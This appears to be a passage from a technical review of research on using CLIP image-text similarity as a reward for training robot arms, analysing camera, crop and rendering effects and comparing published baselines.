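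Mahmoudieh and colleagues don't explain how they choose a caption when several rules hold. In the last row, the only matching caption is one few people would choose. An agent trained to put the yellow block on the right could in principle earn reward by holding it in the air, slightly right of centre. The good results on the placing task suggest that this wasn't a serious problem, perhaps because of how the researchers handled overlapping rules.

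Like the hand-coded stacking reward, the rule for "on top of" uses a horizontal threshold and a vertical one. The main difference is that the rule uses pixel positions estimated by CLIP, while the hand-coded reward uses true positions from the simulator. A person still has to define each relation in numbers, but only once, and the definition then applies to any pair of objects that CLIP can find.

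### Retraining CLIP and computing the reward

The captioned pictures are used to train a new model with the same structure as CLIP and a similar contrastive loss. Only a few captions are possible for two blocks, so the same caption will often appear several times in a batch, and the standard loss then treats some correct matches as wrong. That loss still pushes different captions apart, as the reward requires.

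Mahmoudieh and colleagues write that they started from CLIP's pretrained encoders, but also that training from scratch on the new data worked well, so it is somewhat unclear which starting point they used. If a model trained from scratch does equally well, CLIP's pretraining on 400 million image-text pairs contributes to this reward only by helping to locate the blocks for the captions, and another method of finding named objects could replace CLIP entirely.

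During the arm's training, the program scores the current picture $\psi(s)$ against the goal sentence $l$ and against a set of negative sentences $n_1, n_2, \dots$ The reward is

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E_L(l) \cdot E_I(\psi(s)) > \max_j \; E_L(n_j) \cdot E_I(\psi(s)) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with the encoders of the retrained model. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found that this worked better than using the dot product directly, and it spares the user from choosing a threshold for the score. They don't list the negative sentences, although the choice matters. If the goal is "yellow on top of red" and the only negative is "yellow to the left of red", a picture with the yellow block on the right may well count as a success.

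### The results

On all three tasks, agents trained on this spatially grounded reward did as well as agents trained on the hand-coded reward or on VICE. Mahmoudieh and colleagues show the comparison as learning curves and don't report the final values. With three seeds, a small difference between the rewards could easily have gone unnoticed.

All three rewards are 0 or 1, so an agent should learn equally well from any of them if they mark the same frames as showing the goal. The result therefore means that the retrained model recognised the finished task about as well as the simulator did, even while the agent was searching for high rewards. This is a harder test than ranking recorded frames. However, the situations varied little, and the model had trained on random pictures of the same scene.

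The spatially grounded reward succeeded where the raw reward failed, but it differed in two ways. It used a retrained model, and it compared the goal with negative sentences instead of using the similarity score directly as the reward. Mahmoudieh and colleagues don't report a run with unmodified CLIP and negative sentences, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

Negative sentences can help without any retraining, at least for simpler goals. The Google DeepMind team behind *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* left its CLIP models unchanged and computed the probability of the goal sentence among a set of other possible goals:

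$$p = \frac{e^{\,E_I(\psi(s)) \cdot E_L(l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{\,E_I(\psi(s)) \cdot E_L(l')/\tau}} .$$

When $p$ exceeded a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended, so the agent couldn't collect the reward repeatedly. In a simulated house, agents learned to find objects, lift them and place them near other objects. The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward during training but stayed lower, because the model sometimes classified failures as successes. The paper reports no case in which the true reward fell while the CLIP reward kept rising.

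"Near" is a looser relation than "on top of" or "to the right of". The largest of these CLIP models had 1.4 billion parameters. In the block tasks, comparing "right of" with "left of" would depend entirely on the small part of the embedding that encodes the relation. The benchmark scores were close to chance, which suggests that negative sentences alone wouldn't have been enough for the block tasks and that the retraining was needed.

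The program could have used CLIP more simply, without a retrained model, by applying its rules at every timestep and giving a reward whenever the goal caption matched. The retrained model may be more reliable, because errors in single heatmaps partly average out over many pictures, but Mahmoudieh and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two methods.

They also used the reward to train arms on 18 block tasks, with PPO for 200,000 steps, and then trained a single policy to copy the resulting behaviour, given the camera image and the goal sentence. This language-conditioned policy averaged a hand-coded reward of 29.89 per episode on the training tasks and 22.41 on 18 tasks with a block colour absent from training. A policy that received no goal averaged 17.91 and 14.82.

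The approach covers only goals that a rule about positions can describe. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell note in their conference slides that it does not cover poses, or states such as a closed door. The kitchen experiments of Cui and colleagues had nearly the opposite limits, since CLIP could recognise an open door but the method excluded goals that differ only in position.

More recent work has combined the two kinds of reward. Zhang and colleagues added their CLIP reward to the dense hand-coded rewards of simulated robot tasks in ManiSkill and trained the agents with PPO. With all other settings unchanged, adding the CLIP reward could speed up learning and raise success rates. The hand-coded reward still specified where the objects should go, so the results don't show that agents could learn the tasks from the CLIP reward alone.

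### The dispute over "zero-shot"

Mahmoudieh and colleagues' reward model takes only a sentence written by the user and camera images. They call it zero-shot because it uses no true state, demonstrations, goal images or environment reward, during or after training. By this standard, VICE uses privileged information because it needs images of the completed task.

Rocamonde and colleagues credit them as the first to use CLIP successfully as a reward for robotic manipulation with goals described in words, but object that this required fine-tuning on "a carefully crafted dataset for a robotics task". They count the method among the "complex ad-hoc procedures" for extracting rewards from such models. They present their own approach, which leaves CLIP unchanged, as more practical and needing less data.

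The description of the dataset is only partly fair. The pictures came from random positions and movements, nobody selected or labelled them, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues say they used the plainest spatial descriptions they could think of. Their care went into the rules, thresholds and camera views. The base reward in the earlier paper, which is nearly the same as the basic reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, had already trained an agent on the pendulum without fine-tuning. Rocamonde and colleagues, for their part, changed the look of their humanoid scene to suit CLIP.

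Still, the objection holds for the arm tasks, because the reward model had trained on the same scene and the same relations. Its training data presumably included pictures captioned "yellow block on top of red block", which are machine-labeled examples of the finished stacking task. On a real robot, someone would also have to keep rearranging the blocks while the camera collected the training pictures.

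Once the model has learned the nine relations for a set of objects, a user can specify any combination of those relations as a goal without collecting more data. A new object requires a name that CLIP can use to locate it and another round of retraining, and a new kind of goal requires a new rule.

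## Changing the camera, the crop and the rendering

The same task state can give CLIP many different images, depending on the camera position, the simulator's rendering and the crop. The early studies mostly fixed these choices in advance and reported results for a single setting.

### What the image encoder receives

CLIP's image encoder takes a square picture, usually 224 by 224 pixels. The standard preprocessing resizes the camera frame so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to the central square. It then adjusts the colour values to the range used in CLIP's training.

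A common camera frame is 640 pixels wide and 480 high. Resizing gives

$$480 \times \tfrac{224}{480} = 224, \qquad 640 \times \tfrac{224}{480} \approx 299 ,$$

and the crop keeps 224 of the 299 columns. A quarter of the width disappears, or 80 pixels of the original frame on each side. A block 20 pixels wide in the original shrinks to $20 \times 224/480 \approx 9.3$ pixels.

ViT-B/32, one of the CLIP models OpenAI released, divides the square into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each patch into one vector before relating the patches to each other. The block covers about 9% of a patch. Two such blocks, stacked, measure about 9 by 19 pixels and can fit inside a single patch. CLIP may still register them, since each patch vector has 768 numbers, but that one vector then has to encode which block is on top. If the camera moves slightly, the border between two patches may run through the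 stack, so that the same arrangement is split across two vectors.

The three larger models that Rocamonde and colleagues compared use patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which the block still wouldn't fill. OpenAI also released a version of one model for pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, in which the block would be 14 pixels wide, the width of one patch.

The crop can also change what the reward measures. If the arm pushes a block into the discarded margin, the reward no longer depends on where the block is. Goal photographs are cropped the same way, so a tall photograph of a fridge may lose the top or bottom door.

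A forum post, *Proper way to handle non-square images with CLIP?*, lists three alternatives to cropping. For the 640 by 480 frame they work out as follows:

| Method | Part of the frame kept | Size of the 20-pixel block | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central crop | 75% of the width | 9.3 × 9.3 | Objects near the sides disappear |
| Black margins | All | 7 × 7 | Objects shrink, and a quarter of the input is black |
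| Squashing to a square | All | 7 × 9.3 | Shapes become narrower |
| Keeping the rectangle | All | 9.3 × 9.3 | The model must adapt its position information to a new shape |

OpenCLIP's *image preprocessing*, a guide to the library that supplied the three larger models, shows how to replace a model's default resizing method with squashing. It also gives an example of a custom procedure that resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels before cropping to 224, which would keep only 66% of the width and 88% of the height of our frame. In *Image embeddings are different from the official OpenAI clip model*, a user of the Hugging Face model library found that even two versions of the standard crop can produce different pixels, and therefore different embeddings. The difference was subtle, and its effect on a robot's reward is unknown.

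Neither Cui and colleagues nor Rocamonde and colleagues report the size of their camera frames, so readers can't work out how much the crop removed. The language-conditioned policy of Mahmoudieh and colleagues used images of 128 by 128 pixels. If their CLIP rewards used the same square images, the crop removed nothing and the preprocessing enlarged them by a factor of 1.75 without adding detail. In that case, cropping can't explain why unmodified CLIP failed on their block tasks.

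### One microwave, several viewpoints

Cui and colleagues scored the same microwave-opening attempts from different viewpoints and got different curves. They used delta similarity with cosine, so subtracting the first frame didn't remove the camera's influence. They don't report how the viewpoint affected the top-25 success rate or a trained policy.

Different curves aren't necessarily a problem. In this invented example, three cameras watch the same door:

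| Camera | Door closed | Door half open | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear view | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B, clear view from further away | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| C, arm covers the open door | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Cameras A and B give quite different scores but the same ranking, so an agent could learn to open the door using either. With camera C, the agent would get the highest reward by holding the door half open. Cui and colleagues showed that the score depends on the viewpoint, but a user also needs to know how often a viewpoint has the same problem as C.

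To reduce the effect, they recommend filming from several viewpoints and averaging the scores. With $V$ cameras, $\psi_v(s)$ for the picture from camera $v$, and a goal in words, the average raw similarity is

$$\bar R(s) = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \cos\big(E_L(l),\, E_I(\psi_v(s))\big).$$

Averaging cameras A and C gives 0.20, 0.255 and 0.26, so the open door again scores highest, narrowly. If a third camera has the same blocked view as C, the averages become 0.20, 0.257 and 0.247, and the half-open door scores highest. Averaging helps when the cameras' errors differ, but it can't correct an error they share, such as CLIP's tendency to give similar scores regardless of which block is on top.

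Cui and colleagues add that several viewpoints may not be available in some real applications. Their alternative is to filter or reweight the goal images by their similarity to the robot's images. This could favour goal images with similar colours or backgrounds over those with a similar viewpoint, because a single embedding encodes all three.

### The arm in front of the object

They also scored real footage of robots opening a microwave, a cabinet, an oven, a drawer, and the top and bottom doors of a fridge. The scores from all three encoders were sensitive to the image crop and to the arm hiding the object. For this footage, the paper gives example frames with score curves but no success rates for different crops.

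The arm has to touch the object to do the task, so it often covers the handle or the door just as the door opens or closes. The score can therefore drop as the robot succeeds. The arm also moves throughout the attempt while the rest of the kitchen stays still, and delta similarity doesn't remove the effect of this movement.

In their conclusion, Cui and colleagues write that this sensitivity "often requires removing the robot arm from the camera view". They don't say which experiments they did this for, or how. A simulator can render the scene without the arm. A real arm would have to move aside before each picture, which is possible when checking a finished task but impractical for a reward at every timestep. Cui and colleagues suggest using existing software to find the arm in the image (segmentation) and fill the gap with a plausible background (in-painting). But if the arm covers the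 microwave door, the filled-in image may not show whether the door is really open, which is what the reward is supposed to measure.

Only one of their remedies comes with a measurement:

| Remedy | What Cui and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Averaging over viewpoints | Recommended it |
| Filtering or reweighting goal images | Suggested it; possibly used it in the offline experiment |
| Using several goal images | Measured its effect on the ranking of kitchen frames |
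| Removing the arm from view | Often did it, but report no comparison with and without the arm |
| Segmentation and in-painting | Suggested them |

The researchers drew goal samples five times for each number of samples. Using several samples generally improved the ranking and made the signal smoother. It also makes the goal less dependent on the angle and lighting of any one photograph, but it doesn't help if the arm blocks the robot's own camera.

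### A camera for each spatial relation

The choice of camera also depends on the spatial relation in the goal, such as "behind" or "inside of". Mahmoudieh and colleagues wrote captions using position rules that compare pixel coordinates, and each rule works only when the camera views the scene from a suitable direction.

Let $x$ be an object's position from left to right, $d$ its distance away from the front camera and $z$ its height. If the camera tilts downward by an angle $\theta$, and we ignore perspective, the object appears at

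$$\text{horizontal} = x, \qquad \text{vertical} = z\cos\theta + d\sin\theta .$$

A level front camera has $\theta = 0$, so its picture shows $x$ and $z$ but not $d$. Mahmoudieh and colleagues use this view for "left of", "right of", "on top of", "below" and "in between". Two blocks 20 centimetres apart in depth can appear in the same place, so the view doesn't work for "in front of" and "behind". They use a camera on the left side for these two relations, which makes depth the horizontal coordinate.

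For "close to" and "inside of", they tilt the front camera down by 45 degrees. The vertical image coordinate is then about $0.71\,(z + d)$, so a single view shows whether two pucks are approaching each other both sideways and in depth. The tilted camera can also see into a container whose wall would hide the object from a level camera.

In the tilted view, height and depth enter the formula as a sum, so a block 5 centimetres higher appears at the same level as one 5 centimetres further back. A program that uses only the positions of the objects in this camera's picture could therefore confuse "on top of" with "behind". With a level front camera, a block held in the air behind another could look stacked on it.

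The goal sentence therefore determines which camera the reward needs. A goal that combines relations, such as a cup inside a box that stands behind a plate, needs at least two cameras. The designer also has to choose the viewpoint that defines "left" and "right", because they swap when the camera moves to the other side of the table.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues explain these choices but don't report training with an unsuitable camera. Their manipulation tasks were planar, so depth probably varied little, and an unsuitable camera might have done less harm than it would on an ordinary table. They slightly varied the image crop when training the language-conditioned policy, to make it more robust. They don't mention doing the same for the reward model, so we don't know how far its camera could move before the rewards became unreliable.

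### The kneeling humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues ran the one controlled comparison here in which agents trained on an unmodified CLIP reward under different visual conditions. They changed two things about the standard simulated humanoid. They gave its body and the background more realistic colours, after a similar change had made MountainCar learnable, and they replaced the camera that moved with the agent with a fixed one, angled slightly down. For the kneeling task, Rocamonde and colleagues report the results of three combinations:

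| Camera | Textures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Original | New | 91% |
| New | New | 100% |

They conclude that the textures were crucial, adding 55 percentage points, and that the camera helped modestly, adding another 9. The 55-point gain is fairly convincing evidence that rendering affected what the agent learned, and not only how the scores looked on a graph.

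The comparison between textures and camera is less secure. With the new textures, the agent already succeeded 91% of the time, so the new camera could add at most 9 points. A result for the new camera with the original textures is missing. If the success rate there had reached 90%, the two changes would have been about equally useful, and either alone would have been nearly enough. If it had stayed near 36%, the ranking by Rocamonde and colleagues would be right.

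Differences between training runs could also account for part of the result. They don't say how many runs each row covers. For their main results, they trained with four random seeds and evaluated the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, using 100 episodes. A hundred episodes are enough to measure one trained agent well, but another run with the same camera might produce a better or worse agent. Such variation could more easily explain the 9-point difference than the 55-point one.

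An episode counts as successful if the humanoid kneels for at least 50 of its 100 timesteps, so a moderate change in behaviour can cause a large change in success rate. For example, if an agent went from usually kneeling for 45 steps to usually kneeling for 55, its success rate would rise from close to 0% to close to 100%.

One of the researchers judged the episodes and could presumably see which textures each video used. The camera may have affected the judging as well as the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues moved it because the original position could make some tasks "impossible to evaluate". A human judge would also find it hard to confirm from a bad angle that both of the humanoid's knees are on the floor, which is required to count as kneeling.

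The new textures may have helped because they made the limbs stand out more clearly, rather than because they looked more realistic, since they changed the colours of both the body and the background. A test with unrealistic but high-contrast colours could separate the two explanations. This matters for robot arms because painting the gripper a contrasting colour is much easier than making a whole simulator photorealistic.

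The choice of CLIP model may have mattered even more than the scene. The three smaller models reached 0% on the same task, presumably with the new textures and camera, while the 36% for the original scene presumably comes from the largest model. If so, the largest model did better in the original scene than the smaller ones did in the improved scene.

### Later tests with several cameras

More recent studies confirm that image-based rewards change with the camera. *MARVL* (2026), which develops rewards for robotic manipulation, switched the camera at random every five steps while an arm followed a correct trajectory. The unmodified vision-language model's reward fluctuated drastically, while the reward from *MARVL*'s fine-tuned encoder stayed consistent.

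The switching test is a good test of how a reward would respond to a camera that someone bumps or moves, but it is too severe for fixed cameras. In the invented example above, switching between A and B would also make the reward jump wildly, although each camera alone ranks the states correctly. However, *MARVL* also plots the raw CLIP reward separately from the switching test, again on correct trajectories, and that reward often fell as the arm approached the goal, so steadying the camera would not by itself solve the problem.

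*RMTL* (2026) uses the averaging that Cui and colleagues had recommended. It scores each state from six fixed viewpoints with a vision-language model and trains an arm with PPO on the mean. Cui and colleagues wanted to reduce differences in viewpoint between the robot's pictures and the goal images, whereas *RMTL* uses several cameras because a single view can miss something important. The gripper may hide the cube, a close-up may leave out the overall position, and a wide view may show too little of the contact between gripper and object. On one example frame, the six scores differed substantially. Over two full attempts, the mean changed more smoothly than the score from any single camera.

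A smoother reward is easier to learn from if it increases as the robot gets closer to completing the task. Smoothness alone doesn't show this, since a score that ignored the cube would be smooth too. Using six cameras also requires six times as many pictures as using one. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid runs lasted 10 million steps, so six cameras would have required 60 million pictures per run.

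The clearest measurement of averaging comes from a reward model trained for robots, not from CLIP similarity. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) evaluated rewards on recordings of a real Franka arm placing a cup on a plate of the same colour, picking up a cup and stacking cups. A fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist filmed each attempt. The measure was Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}} ,$$

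which compares the order of the predicted progress values with the order of the true ones. A model trained on both cameras reached 0.844 to 0.849 with either camera alone and 0.869 with the average of the two. If there were no ties, this would mean that the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 92% to 93.5%.

The gain is small, perhaps because the trained model already did well from each camera. Unmodified CLIP makes more mistakes, so averaging has more to correct, but many of those mistakes may be common to all cameras. We can't tell from the trained model's result which effect is stronger.

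A plain average also gives every camera the same weight, including those that show little of the task. *TeViR* (2025), whose reward comes from a model that generates videos from text, adjusted the camera weights for each task in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Using the left and top views improved performance. Such adjustments can improve a reward, but they make a zero-shot method less convenient because someone has to find out which views work for each new task. For real robots, *TeViR* proposes placing the cameras well from the start.

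Another option is to train a reward model that ignores the viewpoint. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) fine-tunes SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP. It argues for training on several views, using two views of one Meta-World scene to illustrate occlusion. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* measured how much the rewards of two trained models changed when a second camera showed the same attempt. The change was 18.5% for ReWiND, an existing model, and 3.2% for DiTaR, the paper's own model.

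It also tested zooming, which resembles a change of crop. In one Meta-World example, zooming changed the average reward by 314.1% for VIPER, 33.5% for the Diffusion Reward model, 42.2% for ReWiND and 1.4% for DiTaR. These percentages can mislead, because a relative change can be huge when the original reward is close to zero. Zooming lowered ReWiND's average reward, but the reward still rose over the course of the attempt, so it may have remained useful for training. None of these models uses a raw CLIP similarity.

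*MVR* (2026) shapes rewards with videos from several viewpoints and includes a CLIP reward like that of Rocamonde and colleagues among its baselines. MVR uses ViCLIP, a video encoder, while the baseline uses a CLIP model for single images, so the extra cameras alone couldn't explain a difference in their results. The baseline's CLIP model is also only the second-largest of the four used in the humanoid experiments, where the agent trained with it never learned to kneel.

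### How much framing explains for robot arms

No published experiment seems to have trained a robot arm on an unmodified CLIP reward while varying only the camera, the crop or the textures. The humanoid result is a weak substitute because kneeling is a property of one large body, and nothing has to move in front of it. In tabletop tasks, the objects may be only a few pixels wide, the goal may be a relation between them, and the arm regularly blocks part of the view. The camera probably matters more for these tasks than it did for the humanoid.

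When Mahmoudieh and colleagues retrained CLIP on pictures of their block scene, it recognised the relations that unmodified CLIP had missed. If both versions used the same cameras, the pictures contained enough information to recognise those relations, so a blocked or badly chosen view wasn't the main reason unmodified CLIP failed. A closer camera might still have made the relations easier for it to detect.

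In the kitchen, CLIP ranked the same recordings far better when the goals were same-scene images than when they were text. The robot's camera and the rendering were the same in both cases, so they can't explain this gap by themselves. They may explain part of the smaller gap between same-scene images and internet photographs, since same-scene images share the simulator's look and probably its viewpoint. But internet photographs also show different microwaves and doors, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

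There is good evidence that framing changes CLIP's scores, and one fairly strong result indicates that rendering changed what a humanoid learned. It is plausible that framing decided whether robot arms succeeded or failed, but this has not been tested.

Real cameras would remove the problem of artificial textures, but realism isn't enough, because CLIP ranked frames from real videos of people opening things worse than both ImageNet encoders did. A proper test on an arm would include every combination of old and new textures and cameras, with several training runs for each. If the policy also learns from images, as in the block tasks, its camera and textures would have to stay fixed while the reward's images changed. Otherwise a better view could help the arm find the block without making the CLIP reward more accurate.

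## Reaching and manipulation in later comparisons with CLIP as the baseline

Since 2024, several other groups have tried unmodified CLIP on robot arms, usually as a baseline for their own methods. Most used Meta-World, where a simulated arm performs tasks such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or moving its gripper to a given point. In some studies CLIP was the only reward, while in others it supplemented a reward for completing the task, which tests something different. All the studies described the goals in words, and none trained an arm using unmodified CLIP's comparison with a goal image as the only reward.

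### Steering an arm by CLIP's score

Shibata, Deguchi and Taguchi (2024), in *CLIP Feature-Based Randomized Control Using Images and Text for Multiple Tasks*, used CLIP to steer a robot directly, without training a policy. The user supplies an instruction $l_1$, such as "open a drawer with a drawer handle", and its opposite $l_2$. A fixed camera films the scene, and after each move the program compares the change in the picture with both texts:

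$$R_k = \cos\big(E_I(X_t) - E_I(X_{t-1}),\; E_L(l_k)\big), \qquad k = 1, 2.$$

If $R_1 - R_2$ is positive, the change looks more like opening than closing. The controller makes a random move along each axis, divides $R_1 - R_2$ by the distance moved along that axis, and uses the result as the slope for gradient ascent. In effect, it continues the random move if the change looked more like opening and reverses it otherwise.

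The simulation program has access to the handle's position and adds a term that pulls the gripper toward it. Another rule frees the arm when it gets stuck. CLIP only has to indicate which way the handle should go, so these experiments don't test reaching.

Shibata and colleagues also measured how often CLIP puts two frames in the right order, which they call the text accuracy rate. Let $y$ be the negative of the handle's distance from its target, so that $y$ rises with progress. For a pair of frames, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ computed from the change between them and $\Delta y$ the progress made, the rate is

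$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n, \qquad a_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (R_1 - R_2)\,\Delta y \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The table shows success rates, with text accuracy in brackets. The first six tasks are from Meta-World, with 100 trials each, and the last two used real robots, with 30 trials each. Each accuracy figure comes from 2,000 pairs of frames, and guessing would give about 50%.

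| Task | PPO | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | Fine-tuned ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 80% | 59% (50%) | 66% (73%) | 93% (94%) |
| Open drawer | 0% | 22% (49%) | 49% (69%) | 94% (95%) |
| Close door | 96% | 96% (55%) | 98% (73%) | 99% (97%) |
| Open door | 0% | 17% (63%) | 21% (78%) | 82% (94%) |
| Close window | 100% | 93% (52%) | 93% (71%) | 93% (90%) |
| Open window | 91% | 87% (68%) | 89% (73%) | 90% (91%) |
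| Put chair under table (real) | – | 43% (66%) | 23% (50%) | 83% (89%) |
| Put box next to box (real) | – | 27% (48%) | 50% (73%) | 80% (95%) |

Shibata and colleagues conclude that higher text accuracy leads to higher success. This fits the drawer tasks and both real tasks well. On the chair task, the usual order of the two unmodified models reverses in both accuracy and success, which also fits. But the controller closed the window in 93% of trials with each of the three models, although their accuracy ranged from 52% to 90%.

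An accuracy of 50% is chance, so some of these results show what the controller can do with almost no help from CLIP. The controller closed the drawer in 59% of trials and opened it in 22%. On the real robots, the corresponding rates are 23% and 27%. Closing a door or window seems to need even less guidance, probably because an arm drawn to the handle often pushes it the right way. The unmodified models' high scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about CLIP. The clearest evidence that CLIP helps comes from opening the drawer, where success more than doubled when ViT-L/14 replaced ViT-B/32.

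Opening the door is harder to explain. ViT-L/14 ordered 78% of the pairs correctly but succeeded in only 21% of trials. An episode has 1,000 steps, half of them guided by CLIP. If each guided step were independently right 78% of the time, right moves would outnumber wrong ones by about

$$500 \times (0.78 - 0.22) = 280 ,$$

which should be plenty. The arm was physically capable of the task, because a version of the controller that knew the target position succeeded in 89% of trials. CLIP's errors may cluster in certain positions, where they keep turning the arm back. The accuracy rate may also be too optimistic, since it comes from randomly chosen pairs of frames, while the controller has to compare consecutive frames that look much more alike.

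Shibata and colleagues trained one PPO policy for all six simulated tasks, using Meta-World's hand-coded rewards, for 3,000 episodes. It succeeded 61% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the CLIP controller with ViT-B/32 and 69% with ViT-L/14. The PPO policy learned to approach the drawer and door handles but not to pull the drawer or door open. These results don't settle whether CLIP or a hand-coded reward is better, because the CLIP controller's attraction to the handle was built in, while PPO also had to learn to approach it.

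In the real experiments, a small wheeled robot moved a green chair and a robot arm moved a red box. Each object was fixed to its robot, so neither robot had to reach or grasp, and motion-capture cameras tracked the object's position. The goal text used "next to", a spatial relation, and unmodified CLIP had failed as a reward for this kind of goal in the simulated block tasks. Here the opposite text was "away from", so CLIP only had to distinguish approaching from receding, and ViT-L/14 did this fairly well.

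Fine-tuning brought the largest gains, but it required 100,000 simulated images, labelled with the handle's true distance from its target, and 4,000 images for each real robot, so the fine-tuned model is not zero-shot. Shibata and colleagues adjusted the wording of the simulation texts to suit the two unmodified models, so careless prompts probably do not explain the gap.

### CLIP as the only reward

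In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP as a reward by training robot arms on three Meta-World tasks with the raw similarity score as the only reward. The tasks were opening a drawer, getting a soccer ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. Each prompt described the finished state, for example "The drawer is opened."

In their own method, Wang and colleagues show pairs of images to a large vision-language model (Gemini-Pro for these tasks), ask which image is closer to the goal, and train a reward network on the answers. All agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements, and received the true state as input, so only the reward depended on images. The researchers ran five seeds per task and report the results as learning curves, without final numbers. They don't name the CLIP model.

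CLIP solved only CartPole, for which Wang and colleagues reused the prompt of Rocamonde and colleagues. It did poorly on all three arm tasks and on folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. The CLIP score was generally noisy when Wang and colleagues plotted it along an expert's successful attempt at each arm task.

Wang and colleagues moved the camera so that the object was near the centre and made the arm transparent so it couldn't hide the object. Their own reward network succeeded with the same images, so poor images are not a convincing explanation for CLIP's poor results here.

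With the arm removed, however, all pictures look alike while the object stays still, so the agent gets the same CLIP reward wherever the gripper is and has no incentive to reach for the drawer. Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object, which makes accidental contact more likely, but the agent still has to move the object before it can learn anything from CLIP.

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the three tasks with Wang and colleagues' CLIP code and the same task descriptions. They write that CLIP performed better than Wang and colleagues had reported. They found that the similarity reward provided a useful learning signal, although success often went up and down during training. Their own method uses Gemini to rate single images as, for example,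 bad, average or good.

Luu and colleagues don't explain the improvement or state its size. They trained each agent three times and used only ten episodes per evaluation, so chance may account for some of it. In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues' method did worse on soccer than originally reported. The size of the gap between CLIP and the newer methods on these tasks is therefore uncertain, though Luu and colleagues' method outperformed CLIP on all three.

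They also tested CLIP on 20 household tasks in ALFRED, a simulated home in which the agent chooses ready-made actions such as "pick up" and "open". Their method did much better than CLIP, but CLIP had to score single images against instructions such as "put a cup in the fridge, wait and take it out again". The final image of someone holding a cup doesn't show whether it has been in the fridge, so even a perfect image-text model would have trouble with this goal.

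### Reaching, pushing and pressing a button

The only one of these studies to include a pure reaching task for an arm is by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*. They used ten Meta-World tasks with five seeds each and trained SAC agents on the true state for one million steps. Some agents received only a similarity reward. Others received a reward of 1 for success, either alone or combined with the similarity:

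$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho \cos\big(E_L(l),\, E_I(\psi(s_t))\big), \qquad \rho = 0.05 .$$

These are the average success rates:

| Task | Success reward only | Similarity only | Success reward + CLIP | Success reward + adapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Push | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Press button | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Open door | 50% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
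| Open drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Close drawer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Open window | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Close window | 60% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Pick and place | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insert peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 37% | 0% | 38% | 70% |

Only the column for similarity alone bears on whether such a score can replace a reward, and all its entries are zero. Adding goal-baseline regularization didn't help. However, these agents may not have used CLIP at all, because Fu and colleagues don't state which model this baseline used, and their default is LIV, a relative of CLIP designed for robots. The zeros are therefore evidence against rewards from image-text similarity in general, but only probably against unmodified CLIP.

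The agents in the last two columns definitely used CLIP, but they also received the success reward. Adding CLIP raised the average from 37% to 38%. The reaching task rose from 60% to 80%, but with five seeds that could mean that one more agent learned it. Adding LIV, the robotics model, to the success reward instead lowered the average to 28%, which is worse than adding CLIP or using no similarity reward.

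Reaching is also awkward to specify with a text goal, because the target is a point in space and a sentence such as "reach the goal" doesn't give its position. CLIP could help only if something visible marks the point. A goal image would show the position, but Fu and colleagues used goal images only to adapt the similarity model.

Their adaptation keeps CLIP frozen and trains two small networks on its embeddings. The networks learn to score frames from successful attempts above frames from failures, and later frames of a success above earlier ones. Until the first success, the program ranks failed frames by their distance from a goal image in CLIP's embedding space. A second agent, trained only on the success reward, takes turns controlling the arm, which helps when the first gets stuck. In the version with LIV, leaving out the goal image lowered average success from 76% to 70% and success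 at pushing from 80% to 40%. This suggests that goal images can help an arm learn, but it doesn't show that they would suffice as a reward.

Fu and colleagues also looked at what agents did under a similarity reward. In the door task, the gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door, but it never touched the handle. In the window task, it approached the window but didn't touch the handle either. The door agent never recorded a success, so a success reward, if one was available, had no effect.

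The door agent's behaviour shows how a reward can rank recorded frames well and still fail in training. In expert recordings, the door is open when the gripper is in its final position, so a score that responds mainly to the gripper can rank the frames well. In training, the agent can move the gripper to that position and leave the door closed. Making the arm invisible would prevent this error, but it would also remove any signal for reaching, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

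Some agents learned to open the door or the drawer from the success reward alone. In Shibata and colleagues' experiment, PPO scored zero on both tasks with Meta-World's more detailed hand-coded rewards, probably because training was short or one policy had to learn six tasks, rather than because of a weakness in the rewards.

### How much a rival's baseline proves

Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, and the effort spent on CLIP varied a good deal in these studies. Wang and colleagues used prompts that described the finished state, as Rocamonde and colleagues had done. Fu and colleagues' example prompt is a command, "press a button from the top". Like the instructions in the kitchen tests, it may be a poor match for CLIP's training captions, but none of the studies compared commands with descriptions of the finished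 state for a robot arm.

The size of the reward can also put CLIP at a disadvantage. SAC does not simply maximise the reward. It adds a bonus for varied behaviour,

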